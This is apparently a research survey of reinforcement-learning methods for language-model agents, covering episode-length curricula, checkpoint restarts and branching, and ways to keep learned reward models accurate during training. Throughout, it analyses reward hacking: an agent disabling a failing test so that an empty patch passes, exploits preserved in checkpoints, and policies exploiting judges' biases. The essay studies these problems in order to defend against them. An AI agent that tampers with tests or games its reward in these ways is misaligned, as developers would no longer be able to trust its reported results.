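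Kim and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the number of decisions an agent makes without cutting the task short. One lets the agent use larger actions that bundle several steps, and the other divides the goal into subgoals. They report that both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter versions of a task could often solve longer ones without further training.

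*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to mathematics. It joins up to five school-level problems so that each depends on the answer to the one before, and rewards only the final answer. Training began with single problems and added one at each stage. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.57% to 9.82%. Neither training on five-problem chains from the start nor training on a random mixture of lengths improved results on long chains. Every chain in this curriculum is a complete task, so there is never a need to estimate a reward for unfinished work.

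If a developer can build shorter versions of a task, these methods give them the stability of short episodes without their having to estimate the value of unfinished work. But the methods don't make the reward more accurate, and bundling steps into larger actions conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' advice to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate.

### What remains at full length

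None of the agent results above compares the training reward with an independent measure of whether the agent did the task as intended, so they can't show whether a growing budget reduces reward hacking. There is good reason to doubt that it does once the budget reaches full length, because training then optimizes the same return as it would have without the curriculum, and every exploit that fits in a complete episode can earn its full reward.

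The curriculum could still help if the agent had formed honest habits by then and rarely tried anything else. But those habits may not last, since ordinary training in MONA's test-writing experiment taught the model an exploit it had no initial tendency to use. If the total number of training steps is fixed, a curriculum leaves fewer of them for full-length episodes, which might delay an exploit. But it could hasten exploits that need only a few actions, because the agent would practise them from the first stage and they would keep working in every later one.

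MBPO's best schedule on Hopper also lengthened its rollouts, but because the world model was becoming more accurate. ScalingInter-RL raises the limit as training goes on, and Elastic Horizon raises it when the agent succeeds in longer trajectories. Neither checks whether the reward is still accurate at the new length. To serve the same purpose as MBPO's schedule, a growing budget would have to depend on that check, such as comparing the judge's scores with hidden test results on longer trajectories before each increase.

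## What does restarting from real environment checkpoints correct?

Restarting from a checkpoint corrects two weaknesses of ordinary agent training, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. The agent no longer spends most of its steps redoing work it can already do, and training can compare different actions taken from exactly the same situation.

A run from a late checkpoint can reach the real end of the task in a few steps, unlike most of MBPO's branched rollouts, which are cut off before the end. When it does, there are no remaining steps whose value has to be estimated.

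### What a checkpoint has to contain

Copying the conversation isn't enough to restart the bug-fixing agent at step 20 if the agent installed a package at step 12 and started a test server at step 15. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a consistent restart point as the agent's context, the file system, and the running processes with their memory, all from the same boundary between actions. Common tools each save only part of this. A log of the trajectory holds the context, a version-control commit holds the source files someone chose to commit, and a snapshot of a container's disk holds the files but no processes. Belayer, which recovers training runs after crashes, freezes the container, saves the files and processes together, and treats the checkpoint as usable only when both are complete.

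If the parts of a checkpoint don't match, the agent acts on false information. With a context from step 20 and files from step 18, it will rely on edits that the files don't contain. Using a real environment was supposed to rule out such errors about what happens next. Infrastructure faults can have the same effect. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, an out-of-memory error they had injected reached the agent as ordinary output. The agent mistook it for a memory problem in the task and never exposed the real bug.

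A checkpoint can store less if the developer restricts what the agent may do. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), built for long software tasks, runs every command to completion and forbids background processes. Nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends, so a checkpoint needs only the disk and the context. SPROUT saves only the parts of the disk that changed, which makes it practical to take a checkpoint after every turn. It takes none between the tool calls within a turn, because the agent has already committed to all of those calls and no context matches a state halfway through.

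Restoring a checkpoint can't undo changes to outside services, such as an email the agent has sent or a commit it has pushed to a public repository. Zhou and colleagues exclude any set-up in which the agent can write to remote services or shared storage. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, save browser memory as well as files, but restoring closes open network connections. They compare observations and task scores before and after a restore, but caution that these checks can't guarantee identical behavior when outside services or delayed events are involved.

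### Restoring and replaying

A developer without checkpoints can reach the same point by replaying the recorded actions from the start of the task. Chai and colleagues timed both methods for a ten-step prefix. In MobileGym, a simulated phone environment, restoring a checkpoint took 2.97 seconds and replaying took 15.7 seconds. In CUA-Gym-Hub, a collection of computer-use tasks, the times were 3.21 and 11.3 seconds. At MobileGym's rate of about 1.6 seconds per replayed step, restoring is faster for any prefix longer than two steps, and replaying 40 steps would take about a minute.

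Replaying the same actions can also lead to a different state. Pages load at different speeds, and a click that arrives before an animation has finished may land on the wrong button. Replaying is even riskier after a crash, when it may be unclear whether the last action took effect. Repeating that action could, for example, add the same line to a file twice.

### Starting where the agent is unsure

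Chai and colleagues use checkpoints to train an agent that operates a phone or computer through its graphical interface. They first collect successful trajectories from a much stronger model and save checkpoints along them. Restarting from these checkpoints lets the weaker agent practise in late states that it would rarely reach by itself.

To choose among these states, the method samples eight responses at each checkpoint and estimates how likely two of them are to choose different actions:

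disagreement = 1 − Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of samples and nⱼ is the number that chose action j. A split of six to two gives 0.43, and a split of five to three gives 0.54. The method trains on states that score above 0.45, which it calls *pivots*. An existing alternative picks states where the sampled actions earned different rewards, but this skips states where the agent tries several actions and all of them fail.

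Training has two stages. In the first, the agent takes a single step from a pivot and earns 1 if its action matches the stronger model's and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, the length of a run depends on how often the agent completes the task from the beginning:

- Below 25%, it continues with single steps.
- Between 25% and 75%, it runs from the latest pivot to the end of the task. When it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves one pivot earlier.
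- Above 75%, it attempts the whole task.

The table shows average success on tasks that the agent did not train on, always starting from the beginning.

| Training | MobileGym | CUA-Gym-Hub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| GRPO on full episodes | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitating the stronger model's trajectories | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Single steps from pivots only | 48.8% | 52.1% |
| Both stages | 50.2% | 57.9% |

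The full method also used 56% to 61% fewer environment steps than GRPO on full episodes. Single steps from real states account for most of the gain on MobileGym and nearly half of it on CUA-Gym-Hub, just as one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit in MBPO. But this method starts with short runs because a weak agent fails nearly all longer ones, which leaves nothing to compare. Accuracy is not the reason here, since the environment is real and longer runs are no less accurate. By the end, attempts at whole tasks made up more than 80% of training in both environments.

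The single-step reward is a crude proxy for success, though it isn't learned. When the correct action is to type something, the reward ignores the text, so an agent that types the wrong search term still gets the full reward. An action that would have worked gets no reward if it differs from the stronger model's. The second stage can correct these errors once the agent is good enough at a task for the method to score real success.

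### Branching from failed repairs

After an agent fails a task, SPROUT has the same model read the trajectory and test results and choose a turn to go back to. The model also writes the first new turn, which contains reasoning and one or more commands. SPROUT restores the matching checkpoint, executes that turn, and lets the agent continue without further help. In the main sampling experiments, a failed task gets up to four branches, then up to three more if none succeeds.

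On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% in a single attempt and 68.1% in at least one of four independent attempts. With SPROUT it solved 85.8%, using less than half as many tokens as the four attempts. But SPROUT uses information about which tests failed, which isn't available to the independent attempts, so Liu and colleagues describe these results as a measure of exploration with feedback, not of what the agent can do unassisted.

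Restoring the state contributed little by itself. When Liu and colleagues restored the chosen checkpoint but left out the written turn, the success rate was 49.6%, well below that of four fresh attempts. This version ran 183 branches, compared with 325 for the full method, which may explain part of the drop. The checkpoint probably also lowered success by preserving the agent's mistaken assumptions along with its progress. An agent that has spent 20 steps looking for a bug in the wrong file will resume with the same assumption about where the bug is. Hiding the test results from the reviewing model and telling it only that the attempt had failed lowered success to 53.1%.

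Learning from each failure also mattered more than trying many branches at once. Eight branches from a single review solved 76.1% of the tasks, while eight rounds of one branch each solved 91.2% and used fewer tokens.

During training, SPROUT runs two full attempts at each task and grows three branches from each attempt. It writes new first turns only if both attempts fail. The agent then learns from the new turn and what followed, but without the review that produced them. The table compares SPROUT with ordinary GRPO for Qwen3.8-27B, using the same training tasks.

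| | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

Each training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. Here too, the checkpoints and the extra information from the tests were used together, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

### Comparing siblings

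Branching Policy Optimization uses checkpoints mainly to make credit less noisy. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, start with one complete attempt and find the steps where the policy was least certain, as measured by the *entropy* of its choice (which is high when many options have similar probabilities). They restore the environment at each of these steps, sample alternative actions, and run every alternative to the end. The K continuations from one state are *siblings*. Each sibling's advantage is its own return minus the average return of the others:

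Aₖ = Gₖ − (1/(K − 1)) × Σⱼ≠ₖ Gⱼ

Suppose three siblings earn returns of 1, 0 and 0. The first has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others has an advantage of 0 − (1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. Training makes the first sibling's action more likely and the other two actions less likely.

This comparison is fairer than one between independent attempts, whose returns also differ because of what happened earlier. He and colleagues prove that, with K attempts per comparison, it lowers the variance of the advantage by K/(K − 1) times the variance in the chance of success across prefixes. Suppose the agent finds the right file in half of all prefixes and then succeeds 90% of the time, but succeeds only 10% of the time from the other half. With three attempts per comparison, the variance of the advantage is 0.375 for independent attempts and 0.135 for attempts that share a prefix.

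With a 7-billion-parameter model, branching had a higher success rate than GRPO in all three environments: 67.8% versus 62.1% on WebShop, 66.4% versus 60.5% on ALFWorld, and 29.8% versus 24.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The standard GRPO runs used 8 attempts per task, while the default branching set-up generates 13 and then drops some to match. But the gap was similar in a separate WebShop test with about 13 attempts per task: 62.4% without branching and 67.8% with four siblings at each fork. Saving a checkpoint took between 42 milliseconds and 1.9 seconds and added at most 4.2% to the time for an attempt.

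The choice of step also mattered. On WebShop, forking at random steps gave 64.5%, while forking where the policy was most certain gave 60.8%, because the siblings were nearly identical. Choosing high-entropy steps doesn't always help, though. When Liu and colleagues chose restart points by entropy on DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.7% of the tasks, the same share as in four independent attempts.

Sibling comparisons don't show whether the shared prefix was any good. The advantages in the example add up to zero, and would do so however good the prefix was. He et al. pass part of each advantage back to earlier steps, but this credit also averages to zero for any given prefix. Removing it still lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points, so it seems to help for a reason the theory doesn't cover.

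### Rewinding during a task

In the methods above, the training software decides when to return to an earlier state. ReTRAIL lets the agent decide (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Travel Back to Move Forward*). The agent can abandon an unpromising branch, write a short note on what it learned, and reset the environment to an earlier state while keeping the note in its context. Ye and colleagues call this *retrospective exploration*.

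The option to rewind was of little use to an agent that hadn't been trained to use it. On the puzzle game MineSweeper, this option lowered the success rate of an agent trained with GRPO from 54.6% to 51.6%, but raised that of ReTRAIL's agent from 58.8% to 63.5%. ReTRAIL's agent reached 95.3% when it could also rewind after hitting a mine, with up to three attempts in total. Much of that last gain depends on information that only a restorable environment can offer, since the agent learns where a mine is by stepping on it. Ye and colleagues warn that restoring a simulator is not the same as reversing the consequences of actions in the real world.

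ReTRAIL rewards a note by how much more progress the agent makes after the rewind than it made in the abandoned branch. Such a reward could encourage an agent to do badly first so that the next branch looks better. ReTRAIL removes most of that incentive by giving the reward only to the note and stopping credit for ordinary actions at the rewind.

### When a learned judge scores the siblings

Sibling comparisons cancel some of a judge's errors and preserve others. Suppose a learned judge replaces the tests in the three-sibling example. Its score for each sibling is the true return plus an error b that all the siblings share and an error eₖ that belongs to one sibling. Since b appears both in a sibling's score and in the average of the others, it drops out:

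judged advantage = true advantage + eₖ − average error of the other siblings

The table works through four cases, with a judge whose scores have no upper limit.

| Case | Judge's scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge, only A fixes the bug | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Judge overrates all three by 0.3 | 1.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Judge overrates only C by 0.9 | 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.55, −0.95, 0.4 |
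| The same, but no sibling fixes the bug | 0, 0, 0.9 | −0.45, −0.45, 0.9 |

In the second row, the error has no effect on training. In the last row, all three siblings failed, and the advantage of 0.9 consists entirely of the judge's error.

GRPO also cancels errors that are the same for every attempt at a task. Branching extends this to errors that come from the shared prefix. Suppose the judge overrates tidy repositories and the agent tidied this one at step 5. Among independent attempts, those that tidied will outscore those that didn't, and training will reinforce tidying. Siblings that fork at step 20 all inherit the tidy repository, so none of them gains an advantage from it. The variance result from He and colleagues applies to the judge's error as well as to the return, so comparing siblings removes the part of the error that the prefix explains and leaves the rest.

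The cancellation is easily lost. Most judges have a maximum score, and if a prefix raises every sibling's score to that maximum, the real fix earns no advantage over the failures. Some methods also compare branches with more than their siblings. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), for example, calculates advantage by comparing each branch with the whole tree as well as with its siblings. The whole-tree comparison gives the prefix some credit, which sibling comparisons can't do, but it also brings back the judge's errors about the prefix.

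Branching can worsen errors that affect only one sibling. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that forking is wasteful where a model hesitates between wordings that earn the same reward. Under a learned judge, those wordings may earn different rewards. If two siblings submit identical code and one adds a more confident explanation, any difference in their rewards comes from the judge's response to the explanation, and sibling credit isolates that difference very efficiently.

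Methods that reuse successful actions could also spread an exploit. One such method is TriGRPO, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*. When an attempt reaches a state that a successful attempt at the same task passed through, TriGRPO forks the attempt and takes the action that the successful one took. Zhao, Chen and colleagues prove that, on average, this raises the chance of success by the variance of that chance across the possible actions, divided by its mean. For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to choose an action that succeeds 60% of the time or one that succeeds 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. Three quarters of successful attempts used the better action, so copying from them raises the average to 50%.

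The proof holds for any definition of success. On ALFWorld, where the game determines success, TriGRPO reached a 93.8% success rate with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.3% for a method that branches at random. If a judge determined success instead and the 60% action were an exploit, the same mechanism would copy the exploit into other attempts, and an additional imitation term would then train the agent to repeat it.

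None of these papers trains against a learned reward. SPROUT and Branching Policy Optimization use test suites, and the latter also uses the environments' own success checks. TriGRPO uses the final outcome, ReTRAIL uses progress that the environment can verify, and Chai and colleagues use first matches with a stronger model's actions and then task success. A model screens the turns SPROUT writes but doesn't set the reward. He and colleagues mention learned process rewards only as future work. The closest evidence on learned rewards is Choudhury's experiment, in which single turns from real histories were enough for a policy to exploit a learned score.

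### No dynamics error to limit

MBPO starts its rollouts from real states but keeps them short to limit the error from the learned model that generates every later step. SPROUT and Branching Policy Optimization also start from real states, but they continue in the real environment after restoring a checkpoint. Their branches have no dynamics error apart from any flaw in the restore, so they can run to the end of the task.

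Checkpoints can still affect reward error by changing the range of states that the judge has to score. An agent that restarts at step 40 of a 50-step task has ten steps instead of fifty in which to reach unfamiliar states. Five-step windows lowered the bound on judge errors for the same reason. But this only helps if the judge is reliable near the checkpoint. Chai and colleagues' checkpoints come from a stronger model, and a judge trained on the weaker agent's trajectories may never have scored anything like them. SPROUT's checkpoints come from the agent's own attempts, so they are more likely to resemble that judge's training data. However, SPROUT also adds a turn that uses test results the agent normally wouldn't have, and this turn may lead to states unlike those in the training data.

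Feedback from the scorer needs particular care. With real tests, telling the reviewing model why an attempt failed made SPROUT's search much more effective. If a learned judge supplied the explanation instead, the same review would search for whatever the judge scores highly, and each round would start with better information about the judge's weaknesses.

### Exploits saved in the checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint also restores any earlier changes that make an exploit possible. Suppose the bug-fixing agent disables the failing test with the configuration change from the MONA example, and the developer then saves a checkpoint at step 20. Every run from that checkpoint can pass with an empty patch. If all the sibling runs pass, their advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from them. If runs that really fix the bug sometimes break another test, the empty patch earns a higher average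 reward than a real repair.

This exploit takes two steps that are far apart when the agent starts from the beginning of the task, but only one when it starts from the checkpoint. MONA could stop an agent from learning to set up the exploit, but not from learning to submit an empty patch in a state where the change had already been made.

Whether training also reinforces the configuration change depends on how a method credits the prefix. Comparing only sibling branches from step 20 gives the prefix no credit on average. SPROUT sometimes gives it full credit, because when both initial attempts at a task fail, the first branch to succeed earns credit for its entire trajectory, including the prefix it inherited. When the test suite is trustworthy, this rewards useful early work that a later mistake had wasted, but it would reward disabling the test if the suite were exploitable.

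Keeping only checkpoints from successful trajectories wouldn't solve the problem, because trajectories that succeed through an exploit would be kept too. A developer could instead compare the test files and configuration with the originals before saving each checkpoint. That would catch this exploit, but only because the developer already knows which files an agent might tamper with.

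## Can real outcomes keep a learned reward accurate during training?

Real outcomes can keep a learned reward accurate enough to train on if developers measure them on the current policy's outputs and the measurement captures what they want. The clearest evidence comes from a single-step task, where a predictor that got no new results ended up ranking proposals worse than chance, while one that got about a hundred more results stayed useful.

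MBPO can correct its learned model with almost no extra work because every real step supplies the true next state and reward. Correcting a reward model in the same way requires true scores for the policy's current behavior, and each score may require a costly experiment or a person's judgment. The idea goes back to early work on learning rewards from human preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 the importance of continuing to improve the reward model during training. It adds that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one, so the correction is limited to behavior the policy has already tried.

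### Checking the proposals that score highest

LM2LM, a method that Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trains a language model to suggest changes to the recipe for training a much smaller one, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The true reward is how much the change improves the small model's predictions of held-out text, and measuring it takes a full training run. At 45 GPU-hours per run, the 25,600 evaluations in a typical reinforcement-learning set-up would cost over $16 million. LM2LM therefore uses a predictor, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, which reads records of past experiments in its prompt and estimates the gain from each new proposal. Its weights never change. Training works as follows:

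1. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes eight changes for each of 256 research situations.
2. The predictor estimates the gain from each change, and training makes the higher-rated proposals more probable.
3. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the system runs about 30 to 40 of the current policy's highest-rated proposals for real.
4. The measured gains join the records in the predictor's prompt, and training continues.

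The predictor starts with 100 records, so 96 training steps use 200 real runs. The table compares three ways to use those runs. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, on tasks the policy did not train on. The untrained policy averaged −7.94.

| Predictor's records | Average real gain |
|---|---|
| 100 at the start, 100 from top-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| 100 at the start, 100 from randomly chosen proposals | 10.84 |
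| 200 at the start, no updates | 14.76 |

Lin and colleagues also tracked a predictor that kept only its original 100 records. It ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at step 16, but only 37% by step 128, where guessing would give 50%. The below-chance result suggests that training had filled the policy's output with proposals that the predictor overrated. With updated records, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

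These two figures come from policies that had diverged, so Lin and colleagues also scored the same proposals with both sets of records. At step 96, the original records gave 46% and the updated records gave 61%. The updated predictor was still unreliable, since about a third of the proposals it reinforced were worse than their group's average.

This is a success by the standard used for short rollouts, because the gap between predicted and real reward stayed smaller than with the original records and real performance was higher. But each proposal is a single action followed by a measurement, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same correction works for a model that scores long trajectories.

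### Why check the top of the ranking?

Training reinforces what the predictor rates highly, so overrated proposals become more common and underrated ones become rarer. Suppose the predictor badly overrates 1% of a batch of 2,048 proposals, or about 20 of them. Checking 31 proposals at random has a 27% chance of finding at least one. If the overrated proposals are also the highest-rated, checking the top 31 finds them all. LM2LM spreads its checks across tasks, so it would find fewer. The drawback of checking the highest-rated proposals is that a good proposal the predictor underrates may never be checked, which wastes an opportunity but doesn't give the policy an error to exploit.

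One change in the experiments, which altered how much text a family of small models called NanoChat processes per update, followed this pattern. The predictor initially gave it a reward of at least 0.7, while its real value was about −1.5. When the top-rated proposals were checked, the first round included seven with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor's reward for the change then turned negative, and its share of NanoChat proposals fell from a peak of 45% to 8% by step 64. Random checks missed the change in the first round, so the predictor kept rewarding it until the second. The policy then took time to respond, and the change peaked at 80% of proposals before declining. With no checks, its share was 79% by step 64.

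However, the advantage of top-rated checks in the table may be due to one misleading record. The first random batch included a change that improved one OLMo model but made others worse. The predictor began to reward this change, which then appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals for the OLMo test situations. These make up 29 of the 60 situations in the table, and their average gain was −6.37 with random checks and 7.39 with top-rated ones. That difference accounts for the whole gap between the overall averages of 10.84 and 17.06. The averages imply that random checks did slightly better than top-rated ones on the other model families (26.9 against 26.1). The NanoChat case is therefore better evidence for checking the top of the ranking.

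### Correcting the scale without correcting the ranking

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) corrects the predicted scores without changing the predictor. Its method, World Model RL (WMRL), trains agents that write programs for machine-learning competitions. A frozen copy of the agent's base model predicts each program's score. For about 10% of the groups of attempts, WMRL also runs the programs and uses the results to fit a *monotone mapping* from predicted to real scores, a function that never gives a lower output for a higher input. WMRL refits this function at every training step and applies it to all predicted scores.

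The table shows average leaderboard percentiles on competitions that the agents did not train on.

| Source of the reward | 4B agent | GPU-hours | 9B agent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real execution | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
| WMRL | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

Mixing real and predicted scores without any correction gave 13.5 and 16.8. Adding the mapping alone raised these to 15.7 and 19.4, so fixing the scale helps. Scale matters because GRPO's updates depend on how far apart the scores in a group are, and a predictor that exaggerates small differences will distort the updates.

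The mapping can't reverse a wrong ranking, though. In the invented example below, both cases have the same predicted scores.

| Program | Predicted | Real, case 1 | Mapped, case 1 | Real, case 2 | Mapped, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first case, the predictor's scores are too high but in the right order, so the mapping recovers every real score. In the second, A is an exploit. The mapping can't put A below B, so the closest fit gives both the average of their real scores. This removes A's advantage over B but doesn't teach the agent that B is better.

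Even that correction requires the exploit to be common. Suppose one in ten of the programs with a predicted score of 0.9 is a worthless exploit and the rest are really worth 0.8. The mapping turns 0.9 into 0.72, so the exploit still beats a legitimate program worth 0.7. The mapping uses only the score, so it can't distinguish the exploit from the nine good programs with the same score. LM2LM's predictor can do better because its records describe each proposal, so it can lower its estimate for one kind of proposal without changing the others.

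Yang and colleagues prove that WMRL's bias shrinks towards zero as training continues, but they assume that the predictor's systematic error is a monotone distortion of the true score, which excludes exploits like A.

WMRL's second defense is to give extra weight to the groups it runs, where an exploit earns its true score. The extra weight grows with the squared error that remains after the mapping. At the end of the warm-up phase, each of these groups counts twice as much as a predicted group, so a tenth of the groups carries about 18% of the total weight. For that tenth to carry half, the squared error would have to grow to eight times its warm-up value, and an exploit could spread a long way before then.

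### Learning the ranking from executed programs

A developer who only needs the ranking can train a model to predict it directly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a *world reward model*. The paper's model, ForeCritic, has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs, each pair labeled with the program that scored higher when executed. It takes two programs and outputs the probability that each would score higher, without simulating either run.

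Lee and colleagues justify this with an argument about information. A simulated run is computed from the task description and code that the judge already has, so unlike real execution, it can't add evidence about which program is better. However long a model reasons about the run, it can't beat the best possible decision from those inputs. Simulation may still help a limited model get closer to that decision.

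ForeCritic chose the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, up from 54.5% before training. General-purpose language models scored 53% to 62%. ForeCritic's accuracy was 71.5% on the 501 pairs where neither program had appeared in training. Lee and colleagues also put ForeCritic into three existing search agents, where it replaced execution during the search in two and a language-model judge in the third. Tasks finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, with average scores about the same or better. A selector that was right on only 56% of pairs made all three agents worse.

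ForeCritic was trained once, and these agents used it to guide search, not as a training reward. On new programs, it is about as accurate as LM2LM's predictor was at step 16, before optimization drove that predictor's accuracy below chance. High accuracy on existing programs is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward will stay accurate during training. Lee and colleagues leave continued learning from an agent's own runs to future work.

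They also suggest settling uncertain decisions by running the programs. ForeCritic's probabilities make this practical, because when it is more than 90% confident, as it is on 38% of pairs, it is right 95.2% of the time. But this would be poor at catching exploits during training, because a policy may find programs that ForeCritic confidently overrates. Choudhury's ensemble of scorers had the same weakness, since its members all overrated the same behavior.

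### Rewards with no test to run

Much of what people want from language models can't be tested by experiment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studies one such task, in which a model replies to patients as a counselor. The reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. An independent benchmark, MindEval, measures the quality of whole support conversations.

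Training on the reward model alone raised the reward model's score throughout, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Dynalize keeps the reward model and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty each time, written as a short description. A smaller model checks every reply against the current list and subtracts 0.5 points for each match. Dynalize removes a penalty once no reply triggers it. With this method, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

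These penalties target the policy's current behavior, as LM2LM's checks do, but they don't use real outcomes. They are based on one model's opinion of another model's preferences, and can only catch habits that a reader would notice in several replies. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged the main MindEval results, which could have favored Dynalize. Dynalize's advantage was about as large when Kimi-K3 judged instead (4.05 against 3.59 at the end of training).

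Baldo and colleagues then extended training to several turns. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one given the conversation so far. The average of these scores determined the credit for every reply. With the reward model alone, MindEval again rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising, and some habits from single-turn training reappeared. Scoring replies in context wasn't enough to prevent hacking, although it might have led the reward model to give a lower score to a fourth reply starting with "Okay" after three others had. With Dynalize, MindEval scores stayed high.

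Scoring every reply therefore didn't prevent exploitation, at least when training averaged the scores into one reward for the whole conversation. The experiment didn't test rewarding each reply by its own score. It also didn't include a version in which the reward model judged the conversation only once, at the end, so it doesn't show whether scoring each reply increased or reduced exploitation.

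### Retraining more than once

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). A policy trained against it showed the same rise and fall on MindEval, mostly through habits that the first policy had not developed. But the new comparisons contained no new human judgments, and the old reward model already rated the preferred replies highly, so this is a weaker test than asking psychologists about the new policy's replies.

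In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining of a reward model in simulation, using a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model compared pairs of answers. The researchers retrained a small reward model on these comparisons, then trained the policy against it. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed from round to round. For most versions of the method, the improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

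The smaller gains from each round roughly match the scaling law for preference data, under which going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 10%. The policy had just 410 million parameters and wrote single replies, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different for a large agent.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable option. These two choices mattered more than the number of rounds. They probably work together, because a restarted policy goes back through behavior that the early comparisons cover.

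Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimization, even though the reward model had improved. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy. A policy that nearly always produces the same kind of answer gives training few alternatives to reinforce. In LM2LM, by contrast, the first correction came while only a minority of proposals contained the harmful NanoChat change, and the policy stopped proposing it. If a correction comes late, the policy may not recover even when the reward is accurate again, so a developer may also have to return to an earlier version of the policy.

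### When the check can be gamed

All of these corrections move the learned reward closer to whatever the check measures. If the policy can exploit the check, the corrections will raise the learned reward for doing so.

Suppose the developer of the bug-fixing agent uses LM2LM's loop, with a judge that reads patches and a test suite that checks the top-rated ones. A patch that disables the failing test might at first get a low score because it looks like cheating. If the test suite checks one such patch anyway, the patch passes and is recorded as a success. The judge then raises its score for similar patches, and training makes them more common. The judge's original low score was more accurate than the test outcome that replaced it. MONA similarly lost its protection when its approval came from measured rewards.

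Agents can exploit checks that have no learned part. The Qwen Team's coding agents tampered with tests, and the racing agents in Çağatan and Zhao's grids exploited a fixed rule. Such checks can't drift, so more frequent updates would have no drift to correct.

A learned prediction can be a better guide to test performance than a real validation score. Machine-learning agents usually compare programs by their validation scores, but Lee and colleagues cite a finding that the program with the better validation score also has the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. ForeCritic, which learned from test scores, picked the program with the better test score more often on an overlapping set of pairs, without running either program.

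LM2LM's check is harder to game than most because the policy can change only the recipe, while the data, the evaluation and the training budget are fixed. A software agent can often edit the files that determine its score, so its developer would have to run the checks on a clean copy of the tests that the agent can't edit.

The developer also needs a measure that is never used to correct the reward. MindEval could reveal the decline in counseling quality because it played no part in training. If the developer uses every available check to correct the reward, the policy will be trained against all of them, and no independent check will remain to detect the next exploit.
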